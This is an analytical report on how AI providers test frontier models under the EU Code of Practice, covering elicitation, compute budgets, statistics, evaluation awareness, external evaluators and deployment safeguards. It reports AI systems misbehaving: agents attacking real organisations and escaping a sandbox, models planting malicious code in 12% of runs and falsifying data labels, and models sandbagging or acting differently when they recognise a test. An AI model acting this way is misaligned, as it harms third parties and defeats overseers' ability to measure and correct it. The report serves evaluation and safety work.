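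The company doesn't have to copy any product exactly, because the scaffolding need only be "equivalent" and the integrations need only "inform" the context. It may also leave out downstream products it doesn't know of, as long as they don't resemble anything it has planned or seen. The outside firm's support agent falls partly within the duty. The firm signs up three months after the tests, but other firms already run support agents on the company's previous model. If the company is studying a malicious email that reaches thousands of such agents, it should build a generic support agent with customer records and a refund function. It doesn't have to guess that this firm will let its agent refund €5,000 without human approval.

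The March 2025 draft went further by requiring, in one of its measures, that evaluations take into account "reasonably foreseeable integrations" as necessary for assessing the risk. In the final chapter, comparable wording appears only in recital (b), while Appendix 3.2 refers to plans and known uses. The draft's operative text therefore covered products that a provider could foresee but had neither planned nor encountered, whereas in the final chapter at most a recital covers them.

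The draft also required some providers to use best efforts to obtain information from downstream firms. This duty covered only providers that did not use the model in any system themselves and could not otherwise assess its risks. The company in the example has its own products, so the duty would not have applied to it. An earlier draft had made collecting information through licences mandatory, but the European Commission's third draft dropped this to give providers more flexibility. The final chapter addresses cooperation with downstream firms on testing only in recital (e).

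Appendix 3.2 also doesn't mention languages, even though the support agent may answer customers mainly in Polish or Greek. The draft had listed best efforts to test in all major European languages as an example of matching the use context.

### Version, instructions, tools and scaffolding

For the hospital scenario, the company needs to test at least the coding agent that subscribers get and the version of the model trained not to refuse.

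The company also has to decide how finished the model must be when it is tested, because training often continues during testing. In April 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts. A newer checkpoint, or saved version of the same model, succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Ten runs are too few to show that the success rate had doubled. But the newer checkpoint also completed an attack on a simulated industrial control system, which no earlier model had done. Testing only the older checkpoint would have missed this.

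The March 2025 draft contained a sensible test of readiness that the final chapter lacks. A model counted as stable once its core functions, such as calling tools, had stopped changing and successive snapshots no longer differed significantly on general benchmarks.

The system prompt can raise or lower a score. The coding agent's prompt helps the model by explaining how to use the agent's tools, but it may also tell the model to decline suspicious work. The company should test its own agent with the prompt it ships. API customers write their own prompts, so for the API, testers should write the prompt an attacker would.

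Tools are harder to match because a more realistic test is harder to contain. The coding agent has internet access, so a faithful test would include it, but the testers are asking the model to attack computers, and with internet access it could attack real ones. During a routine hacking evaluation in 2026, AISI discovered that its AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and it has since changed the security of its test environments. A simulated internet is safer but omits much of what a real attacker would find, so the company may have to accept a less realistic test and record the difference.

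The scaffold determines how well the model can use its tools over a long task. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and five days of work on the hospital program would soon exceed that limit. Many agents use compaction, software that condenses the earlier history so the model can continue. If the shipped agent has compaction and the test scaffold doesn't, the model may no longer have a record on the second day of what it ruled out the day before.

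If the product can divide work among several copies of the model, the test should allow this too. *Regulating AI Agents* points out that the Code's list of risk sources includes collusion and coordination failures between AI systems, which a test of a single copy cannot reveal.

### How many attempts, and how much compute

Suppose the coding agent finds a working exploit in 5% of attempts. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A few failures therefore prove little, because the agent would still fail all ten attempts about 60% of the time.

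The assumption of independence can be badly wrong. If the 5% is an average across twenty programs, and the model always breaks one of them and never breaks the other nineteen, ten attempts at each will still succeed on only 5% of the programs. The company therefore needs the success rate for each task as well as the average.

The number of attempts should also fit the scenario. The criminals can test an exploit on their own copy of the hospital software, so failed attempts do them little harm and they can easily recognise the one that works. Once they are inside a hospital's network, they can't experiment as freely, because a failed attempt might alert the staff.

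Scores need careful reading for the same reason. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short challenges "at least once" and had an average success rate of 59% on a set of longer attack scenarios. The first figure depends on how many attempts Irregular allowed, because each extra attempt gives the model another chance to succeed, whereas more attempts don't in themselves raise an average.

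Testers usually limit the inference compute a model can use in each attempt by capping tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. According to AISI, low caps used to have little effect on results because many earlier models lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes, so longer runs cost more without achieving more. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular reported that recent models benefit from larger token budgets on hacking tasks.

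An unsigned online summary, *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, describes success rates rising by a consistent amount each time the token budget doubles. In its example, the success rate rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million, a little over 5 percentage points for each of about 4.6 doublings. It puts the average cost of a 50-million-token run at about $10. If those figures applied to the coding agent, a company that stopped at 2 million tokens would save a few dollars per run and report one-sixth of the success rate that the criminals could reach with 50 million.

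The effect also appears outside hacking. AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that a single score does not show how much compute an agent could use before stopping. AISI varied the compute budget on seven benchmarks, and success rates rose by up to 25 percent, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. Tasks that take human experts longer also required more tokens, and newer models gained more from large budgets than older ones did.

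That last result creates a problem for the exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models. A new model might match its predecessor at a low cap but perform much better at a high one, so a comparison run only at a low cap could make the new model look no more dangerous.

A result therefore means little without its token budget. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes an AISI estimate that the length of hacking tasks that leading models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months, "given a 2.5M token limit". On the simulated corporate network, AISI let some models use 100 million tokens, forty times as many. The right budget depends on the purpose of the test. For the hospital scenario, the company should work out how many tokens a few subscriptions would provide over five days and treat that as the minimum budget. It should also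 apply the agent's rate limits when testing the shipped version, since these restrict how fast the criminals can work.

### Whether to fine-tune

Fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, teach it an unfamiliar task format or bring out abilities it is withholding. Subscribers to the coding agent can't fine-tune it, so the company doesn't need to do so to match the criminals' abilities. But Appendix 3.2 lists fine-tuning among its examples of how to minimise under-elicitation and deception, and someone who stole the weights could do it. The company would therefore need a good reason to leave fine-tuning out of its tests of the version without safeguards.

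Sandbagging strengthens the case, since better tools won't help if the model is deliberately failing. Research on detecting it is fairly recent. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an auditing game in which it compared ten detection methods.

### A test with the safeguards off

On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network built for practising attacks. According to the institute, the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in. It reported that both models compromised the network without human help in every completed run, that both did original security research, and that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

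Several of the conditions that the institute reported differ from those that the criminals in the hospital scenario would face:

| Condition | AISI's test | Criminals using the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | Off | Refusal training, filters and possibly monitoring across accounts |
| Starting position | Extra access, because of a setup error | Only the access they can obtain themselves |
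| Defenders | None active | Depends on the hospital |
| Human help | None | The group can choose targets and correct mistakes |
| Cost | Median of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra | Affordable, if subscription limits allow enough work |

AISI tested the models with their safeguards off because it wanted to measure their capabilities. That was reasonable, and the company should do the same when it studies the risk from stolen weights. But an ordinary product would run with its safeguards on, so the result doesn't indicate how often a paying subscriber would get past the filters.

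Whether defenders are present depends on the victim rather than the product. AISI had earlier acknowledged that its ranges had no defensive tools and no penalties for setting off alerts, so a noisy attack could score as well as a quiet one. Only some hospitals would catch a noisy attack. The extra starting access is an error. It may have made little difference, but no scenario calls for it, and the company should correct such an error and rerun the test.

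The criminals, however, could increase the risk by rescuing an attack that the model would have abandoned. The $168 cost offers almost no protection because it is trivial next to the proceeds of extortion.

In the same December report, AISI wrote that the result supports OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating for both models. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that level. One of the two ways a model can reach it is by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI's test is strong evidence that the models can do this, but a claim about the coding agent would require a run with the agent's own safeguards switched on.

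GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on AISI's range, but it did less well in a different set-up, FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware. Irregular found that it solved 39% of the hard challenges there, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the "Elite" ones. Its success on AISI's range therefore doesn't mean that it can break into every system.

### Signs that a test has missed something

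A low score may reflect a model's limited capability or a flawed test. The quickest way to find out is to read the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* systematically examined 6,390 transcripts and found quality problems that included refusals and faults in how the models used tools. Appendix 3.4 of the chapter requires providers to give testers enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs and refusals that might artificially lower capability estimates.

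Refusals and broken tools can greatly lower a measured success rate. Suppose the company runs its hospital test 100 times and records five successes, but the transcripts show that the model refused to start in 20 runs and that the compiler was broken in another 15. Only the other 65 runs tested the model's ability, so its success rate was 7.7% rather than 5%. The estimated chance of at least one exploit in ten independent attempts is then 55% rather than 40%.

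Even the corrected figure is an estimate, because the discarded runs might not have gone like the others. The model may refuse most often when a request is clearly dangerous, and those could be the tasks it does best. The company should repair the compiler and repeat the refused tasks with the version trained not to refuse. But when it tests the shipped agent, it should count refusals as results, because subscribers would encounter them too.

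A score that jumps after a modest improvement to the scaffold is another sign of under-elicitation. If adding compaction raises the success rate from 5% to 25%, the original figure mostly reflected the model's poor memory, and a further improvement might raise it again. A sensible rule is to keep improving the set-up until the score stops rising. Even then, the model might be capable of more, because the level at which scores flatten changes from one generation of models to the next, as AISI and Irregular found with token budgets. Measure 4.1 therefore lists under-elicitation among the uncertainties that a provider's safety margin must account for.

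### What providers disclose

Public reports usually include few transcripts, so outsiders can rarely make these checks and depend on what providers publish about their set-ups. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the disclosures of eight developers with Appendix 3.2. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it notes flexible token limits in hacking tests and results over five attempts in some CBRN tests. Those details are useful, but readers cannot judge from the word "flexible" whether a higher limit would have changed the result. The comparison also includes Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which have not signed the Code and so never committed to the appendix.

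AISI's chart for the simulated corporate network is more informative because it shows the average number of completed steps against the number of tokens used, along with how many runs each line is based on. Some models had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. Others had fifteen runs of up to 10 million tokens but only five that went further, so readers can see that there is less evidence beyond that point.

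General commitments are much less useful than specific ones. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists state-of-the-art elicitation among the requirements in its example framework based on the Code. Any provider could copy that line without revealing whether its testers gave the model one attempt or a hundred.

Signatories must describe their elicitation to the AI Office in the Model Report, but the public may see only a summary, so brief public disclosure does not prove that the tests were weak. The March 2025 draft would also have made larger providers explain how well each evaluation covered the expected use context. The final chapter does not include this as a separate requirement, although its glossary suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real world.

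For the hospital test, the company could give most of this information in a few lines: the checkpoint and its safeguards, the system prompt, the tools and scaffold, the number of attempts per task, the token cap, any fine-tuning, and the share of runs that ended in a refusal or a tool failure. It should then list the known differences between the test setup and the shipped agent, starting with the simulated internet.

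## Running the tests to the required standard

A company can test a model with exactly the same tools, prompt and token budget as its product and still get an unreliable result if it runs too few attempts or scores them carelessly, or if the model recognises the test and behaves better than usual. Measure 3.2 and Appendix 3 of the chapter therefore also set standards for the quality of the tests and for the people who run them.

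### What the provider has to run

Under Measure 3.2, a provider's evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art". Samwald and colleagues define the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice", so copying what most competitors do would not be enough. Recital (a) allows a less advanced method only if it can conclusively rule out the risk.

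The provider chooses methods that suit the model and the risk. The measure's examples include question sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies and model organisms. In a human uplift study, researchers give the model to some participants but not to others and compare how well they do. A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a flaw, such as hiding its abilities, to check whether their tests detect it. For the hospital scenario, an uplift study with IT workers who aren't security specialists would show how much the coding agent helps unskilled criminals, which a test of the agent working alone can't show.

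The evaluations must also include open-ended testing, which looks for unexpected behaviour and for the limits of what the model can do. A fixed test detects only the failures that its designers thought to score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published account of tests on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes an incident that such a test could miss. The two products have identical weights but different safeguards. During external testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated computer in which it was working, to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but a test that scored only the assigned task would not have recorded it.

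Anthropic also automates open-ended testing. One model acts as an investigator, inventing users, tools and system prompts based on about 2,100 scenario descriptions. A second model scores the results on several dozen kinds of behaviour. Each tested model goes through about 4,100 sessions. Anthropic warns that the scores depend on the mix of scenarios and are useful mainly for comparing models. They therefore can't measure how often a product will misbehave.

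### Internal validity and reproducibility

Appendix 3.1 requires evaluations to have "high scientific and technical rigour", meaning internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed these three standards for EU evaluations before the Code was final, along with a fourth, portability, which the chapter leaves out.

A test has internal validity if its result is as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting and free of methodological faults. The glossary lists many kinds of evidence for this, including large enough samples, checks of statistical significance, repeated runs under varied conditions, close reading of transcripts, and precautions against training the model on the test questions.

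A model can also find the answers during the test. Anthropic scored Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, and later improved its method for detecting answers that the model had reached in unintended ways. The new method flagged three more answers, and the score fell from 83.97% to 83.73%. In a version of the test with several agents, it flagged eleven. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the model still solved eight. The corrections were tiny, but Anthropic could not have known that without checking. Marking all eleven answers wrong without a rerun would have understated the model's ability.

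Reproducibility means that other people can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. They won't obtain identical transcripts, because models usually produce different text on each run. If the coding agent succeeds in 5% of attempts, one team could easily see three successes in 100 runs and another eight. Their results would still be consistent, because chance alone often produces a difference that large.

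Providers can show reproducibility through peer review, third-party replication, or the use of public tools and APIs. They can also release the test data, code and environment securely to the AI Office, which matters because some of the most realistic tests use private material. For example, outsiders could not rebuild Anthropic's CoBench from a published description, because it gives a model a snapshot of the company's own code, logs and internal messages and asks it to diagnose real problems that the company's engineers solved.

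### Whether documenting a gap closes it

Samwald and colleagues define the standard of external validity as ensuring that evaluations are "suitably calibrated" for their results to serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test environment. A provider may show external validity by documenting the test environment, its diversity, and how it differs from the real world.

A provider needs to do more than list the differences between a test and a product, because the definition requires calibration and mentions documentation only as an example of how a provider might demonstrate it. A list of differences doesn't show how much they change the result.

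A test's instructions can have a very large effect on its results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which the UK's AISI placed the model in a simulated hacking exterior exercise where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. AISI wanted to know whether the model would attack targets outside the exercise, for instance by slipping malicious code into open-source software. The model did so in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out internet access more explicitly.

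Suppose the company in the example ran only the second version and noted that some customers' prompts would be less explicit. The note would be accurate, but readers couldn't know from it that less explicit prompts could make the behaviour thirty times as common. To close this gap between the test and real use, the company would have to test the less explicit prompt as well. Where it can't, as with the real internet in a hacking test, it has to allow for the gap in its safety margin.

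Providers can also use a known limitation of a test to discount a worrying result. In a test of political influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated people rather than real ones. That criticism is fair, but it applies equally to a low score, so a provider that rejects an alarming result for this reason shouldn't later rely on a reassuring one from the same test.

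### How many clean runs a claim needs

In the hospital scenario, one working exploit is enough to show that the coding agent has a dangerous capability. It takes far more evidence to show that the agent almost never does something harmful on its own initiative, such as deleting a user's files without permission.

Suppose the agent takes a harmful action with probability p in each run, and runs are independent. The chance of seeing no harmful action in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%, since any higher value would produce a clean record less often than that. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

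If users start two million runs a day, the results look like this:

| Clean runs in the test | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful actions a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 6,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 300 |
| 54,218 | 0.0055% | 110 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 2 |

The last column shows what the test has not ruled out. It is not a forecast, since the agent might never delete anything, but a thousand clean runs are still compatible with thousands of incidents a day.

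To support the claim "fewer than one in a million", the company needs about three million runs with no harmful action. At $10 each, roughly the cost of a long hacking run, they would cost $30 million. A single harmful action would raise the upper bound on the rate to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of runs, so the company would then need about 4.7 million runs in total, with no further harmful actions.

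Even these figures hold only if the company notices every harmful action. With so many runs, it would have to use another model to read the transcripts. If that model catches only half of the harmful actions, the bound doubles to 6/n.

The runs also have to be independent. If a thousand runs consist of twenty tasks repeated fifty times each, and the agent either always or never misbehaves on a given task, the company has a sample of twenty. If none of those tasks triggers the behaviour, the 95% upper bound on the share of tasks that would is about 14%.

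Above all, the runs must resemble real use. OpenAI's system card describes a test in which the evaluation company Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. The model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs (0.17%). When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, the model falsified none in 20,000 runs, which gives an upper bound of 0.015%, less than a tenth of the ordinary rate. Both results are statistically sound, but each applies only to its own prompt. Few real users explain why accuracy matters, so the second result is weaker evidence about ordinary use, even though it rests on twice as many runs.

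A provider can rarely prove by sampling alone that a harmful behaviour is rarer than one in a million. It can do better by looking for failures where they are most likely, as red-teamers do, and by comparing the new model with an older one whose deployment record it knows. Neither method yields a guaranteed rate, so the provider shouldn't present the result as one.

### When the model recognises the test

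Larger samples don't help if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". The chapter lists a model's ability to know it is being evaluated among the sources of systemic risk.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) credits Needham and colleagues (2025) with the first systematic measurement of this ability. That study, *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test or real use. The score, known as AUROC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools.

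Li and colleagues measured twelve models, most of them newer, on 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored highest in their family. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the difference between their top overall scores isn't evidence of a trend. The improvement within each family is better evidence, though some of it could come from the choice of transcripts. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a real transcript explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed.

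Both studies asked the models directly. A model that can tell a test from real use when asked may not consider the question while working, so Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound. They also assume the models answered honestly, which they couldn't check. Neither measurement shows that models behave differently once they recognise a test.

The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. Apollo had access to GPT-6 Astra for three days and found that the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given this awareness and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. In 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of a test suite for Claude Haiku 4.5 for a similar reason. It wrote that it did not trust the results to represent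 behaviour in the extreme situations the suite was meant to imitate (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Researchers can check whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour by suppressing that awareness and running the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.6 by inhibiting the model's internal representations of being evaluated. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, some misaligned behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. The model may therefore behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. Anthropic also offered a more reassuring explanation: asking "is this a test?" may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would ask the same question with real users.

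For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. In a test for rare and severe behaviour, however, even a modest effect could account for the whole difference between finding no failures and finding a few.

Counting how often a model mentions a test also understates the problem. Anthropic used a tool that translates Mythos 5.1's internal activity into words to study a long simulated conversation with an emotionally dependent user. The model responded well and for a long time wrote nothing about being tested, but internally it represented the conversation as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". The activity came from an early version of the model, and the tool's translations can be wrong, but Anthropic found the same pattern in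 other transcripts.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1 took an unauthorised action while internally treating its environment as fake. If it does this only when it is actually being tested, the tests exaggerate the danger. But models can also mistake a real environment for a test. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models went beyond their permitted scope after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated. AISI doesn't yet know how far such beliefs influence Astra's actions. A coding agent that mistakes a customer's live database for an exercise could do harm that tests of its honesty under observation would not predict.

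Evaluators therefore disagree about what a clean result proves. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra faced very hard hacking tasks with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. It never tried the shortcut, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried it most of the time. A post on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, argues that the situation was contrived and that the model probably recognised this, since in at least half of the runs it reasoned about how it would be graded. OpenAI replies in effect that most of this reasoning concerned whether the task was intentionally impossible. But a model that suspects it is being graded has a reason to behave carefully even if it doesn't know that the shortcut is a trap, so the result is better evidence of an improvement over Sol than of how Astra behaves unobserved.

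### Building tests from real use

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. It kept each conversation unchanged and had the new model write the next turn, using the same software and system prompt as the real product. A second model simulated the tools' responses. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, compared with 73 for Sol, and none as part of a broader misaligned plan.

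To check how realistic the simulation was, OpenAI also showed a model pairs of real and simulated transcripts and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. But Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Some of that gap may be because several other models produced the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model had mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

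This is a much better basis for claims about the coding agent than a set of invented scenarios, because it tests the model inside the product, on work that people really wanted done. OpenAI uses it to estimate relative rates, which is sensible because both models face the same imperfections. Absolute claims are more limited, as the table above shows. Even with no flags of the worst kind in 54,218 tasks, and assuming a perfect monitor, the upper bound still allows about 110 such actions a day at two million runs a day.

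Past data also covers only what people have already done. If the company is about to let its coding agent work unattended overnight, it has no records of such sessions to replay. Data from another model also doesn't fit a new model perfectly. Li and colleagues found that even after a model rewrote the last nine messages of a conversation, traces of the original model's style still affected how much the conversation looked like a test. Anthropic adds real internal sessions to its automated audit only sparingly, because they can tie the audit too closely to one situation and one model's transcripts look unnatural to another.

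The company could build this kind of test for its chat app and coding agent if it has the right to use the data. It can't easily do so for the support agent, because the outside firm holds the customer records and knows which requests went wrong. Without the firm's help, the company would have to invent the customers, and a model may learn to recognise invented customers.

### Who may run the tests

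Appendix 3.4 requires evaluation teams to combine technical skill with knowledge of the particular risk. Evaluators can show they are qualified with a doctorate or recognised publications, a widely used evaluation method they designed, or three years of relevant work. A team for the hospital scenario would need people who understand exploits and people who know how to test models.

The team must have adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes its chains of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering), its internal activations, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Without that version, the team can't tell whether the model is unable to do something or is refusing to do it. The team also needs the system prompt, relevant training data and past results. Because access to a model with few safeguards is dangerous, the provider must secure the tests accordingly.

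The team also needs enough time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but a provider that allows much less should have a good explanation.

Appendix 3.5 requires testing by independent external evaluators as well as by the provider's own staff, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer, or the provider searches early (for example, through a public call open for 20 business days) and still can't appoint anyone qualified. In the second case, the provider must take the added uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. External evaluators are entitled to the same standard of access, information and time as internal teams, and the provider may not store or analyse their test runs without permission.

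Some of the access periods that companies have described are shorter than 20 days. Apollo had three days with Astra, including two with high-volume access to visible reasoning. METR had API access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before release. These figures don't prove a breach of the Code, because evaluators may prepare before access begins and continue their analysis afterwards, and other teams may have had longer. METR also had benchmark scores, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an Anthropic employee. Still, Apollo cited the short period as a reason to draw little from its results, a problem the 20-day figure is meant to prevent.

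### Independence and deeper access

To count as "independent external", an evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider. It must also reach its conclusions free from the provider's control, with contracts and conflict-of-interest policies to protect that freedom.

Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members work in company offices and use company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto publication of their findings, though it can require some redactions.

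Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke, and is too close to the company socially. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them.

An evaluator with social ties to the provider doesn't clearly fail the Code's definition of independence, which mentions financial, operational and management dependence, but a conflict-of-interest policy should still cover such ties. Revocable access is a more serious concern, because an evaluator that expects to lose its access after a harsh report may soften the report. The Code doesn't require employee-like access, so a provider could withdraw it and still comply if the remaining access was adequate.

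METR's first reports provide some evidence of independence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, so readers can't check much of the reasoning behind the conclusions. Deep access can thus improve an assessment while making it harder for others to reproduce.

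In November 2026, OpenAI announced similar agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

### Models or products

METR's embedded work at Anthropic concerns how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. That is relevant to the in-house coding agent in the example, but not to anything customers use. Gyges quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promising in September that embedded evaluators would help assess training pipelines and processes as well as finished models. This extends their work to how models are developed, but not to products. What OpenAI's assessors can examine depends on the scope each has agreed.

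The shorter tests before release mostly examined models rather than whole products. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra in six artificial environments, and METR tested Mythos 5.1 through an API. Anthropic's external evaluators may receive versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. This helps them tell whether a model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it, but it doesn't reproduce a whole product.

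The companies themselves ran some of the tests whose setup was closest to a product, including OpenAI's Codex simulation. In another, Anthropic repeated part of its automated audit with its filters switched on, including those that pass a blocked conversation to an older model. Several scores became slightly worse because the older model was less well aligned, which a test of the new model alone could not have found.

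Outside testers can run into the same difference without intending to. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes evaluators whose prompts to Claude Fable 5 triggered a filter. Through the API they got a refusal, but in Anthropic's own apps an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. Claude Code, the company's coding agent, recorded the switch in a separate log rather than in the answer. Evaluators had to decide whether to measure Fable 5 alone or the combination users would get, and those who overlooked the log could have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

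## Testing safeguards that sit outside the model

Anthropic's API and apps handled blocked prompts to Claude Fable 5 differently because of the software around the model's weights. Many safeguards are part of that software, so a provider that has tested one on a single route to its model may know very little about the other routes.

### What the chapter requires

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations to be appropriate, which includes being "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Samwald and colleagues give the examples of jailbreaking, where a user writes requests that get past the safeguards, and fine-tuning attacks, where someone retrains the model so that it stops refusing. The provider must also take its release and distribution strategy into account, because a filter that is adequate for a model on the provider's servers does not protect a copy that anyone can download.

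Under Appendix 3.3, the more a provider relies on its safeguards to judge the risk acceptable, the more broadly and deeply it must test them. Suppose the version trained not to refuse fails every hacking task, even with good elicitation. The company could then accept the risk whether or not the coding agent's filter works, so a light check of the filter would be enough. If that version instead writes a working exploit in 40% of attempts, the case for release depends almost entirely on the safeguards, and the company's testers should attack them at least as hard as the criminals in the hospital scenario would.

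The provider must consider how far its safeguards work as planned, how far people have circumvented, deactivated or subverted them, and how likely their effectiveness is to change. The provider also uses the results in its Model Report, where it must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test of whether its models could plan and run a political influence campaign without human prompting. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards and training in place. When Anthropic turned the safeguards off, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 each completed more than half of the tasks, although Anthropic judged that a real campaign would still need substantial human direction. The published result doesn't separate the effect of training from that of the other safeguards,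 so it doesn't show how much protection would remain if a way of accessing the model lacked one of them.

### Where safeguards sit

Some safeguards are built into the model's weights, so every copy of the weights includes them. For example, a company can remove dangerous material from the training data or train the model to refuse certain requests.

Other safeguards run on the provider's servers. These include filters on inputs and outputs, limits on how fast a customer can send requests, checks on who holds an account, and monitoring for suspicious patterns across accounts. Measure 5.1 also mentions restricting API access to vetted users and widening it gradually.

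Individual products can have their own safeguards, such as the chat app's system prompt or a rule that the coding agent must ask before deleting files. Downstream firms can add more. For example, the firm behind the support agent might require a person to approve every refund above €100. The company can help by offering these firms tools for reducing risk, which Measure 5.1 lists as a mitigation.

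| Safeguard | Through the company's API | On another company's servers | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Remains, though a fine-tuning service could weaken it | Remains, unless the host allows fine-tuning that weakens it | Remains until someone fine-tunes it away |
| The company's input and output filters | Remain if the company applies them to this route | Remain only if the host runs them | Lost |
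| Account checks and usage monitoring | Cover the API customer, but not that customer's users | Depend on the host | Lost |
| The chat app's system prompt and warnings | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| The outside firm's approval rule for refunds | Protects only that firm's product | Protects only that firm's product | Protects only that firm's product |

The API column is less reassuring than it may look, because if someone misuses the support agent, the company sees only a request from the outside firm's account, mixed with thousands of ordinary ones. The company can suspend the firm, but only the firm can suspend the person responsible, and the company may not know whether the firm checks its users at all. Legal responsibility for the firm's safeguards is a separate question, but the company shouldn't count those safeguards in its assessment without evidence that they exist.

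Once people have downloaded a model's weights, only the safeguards in the model itself are left, and these have to withstand people with full control over it. The company can't add a filter later to copies people already have. Removing dangerous material from the training data may hold up better than refusal training, since an attacker would have to supply the missing knowledge rather than just remove the refusals. The table's last column applies to stolen weights too.

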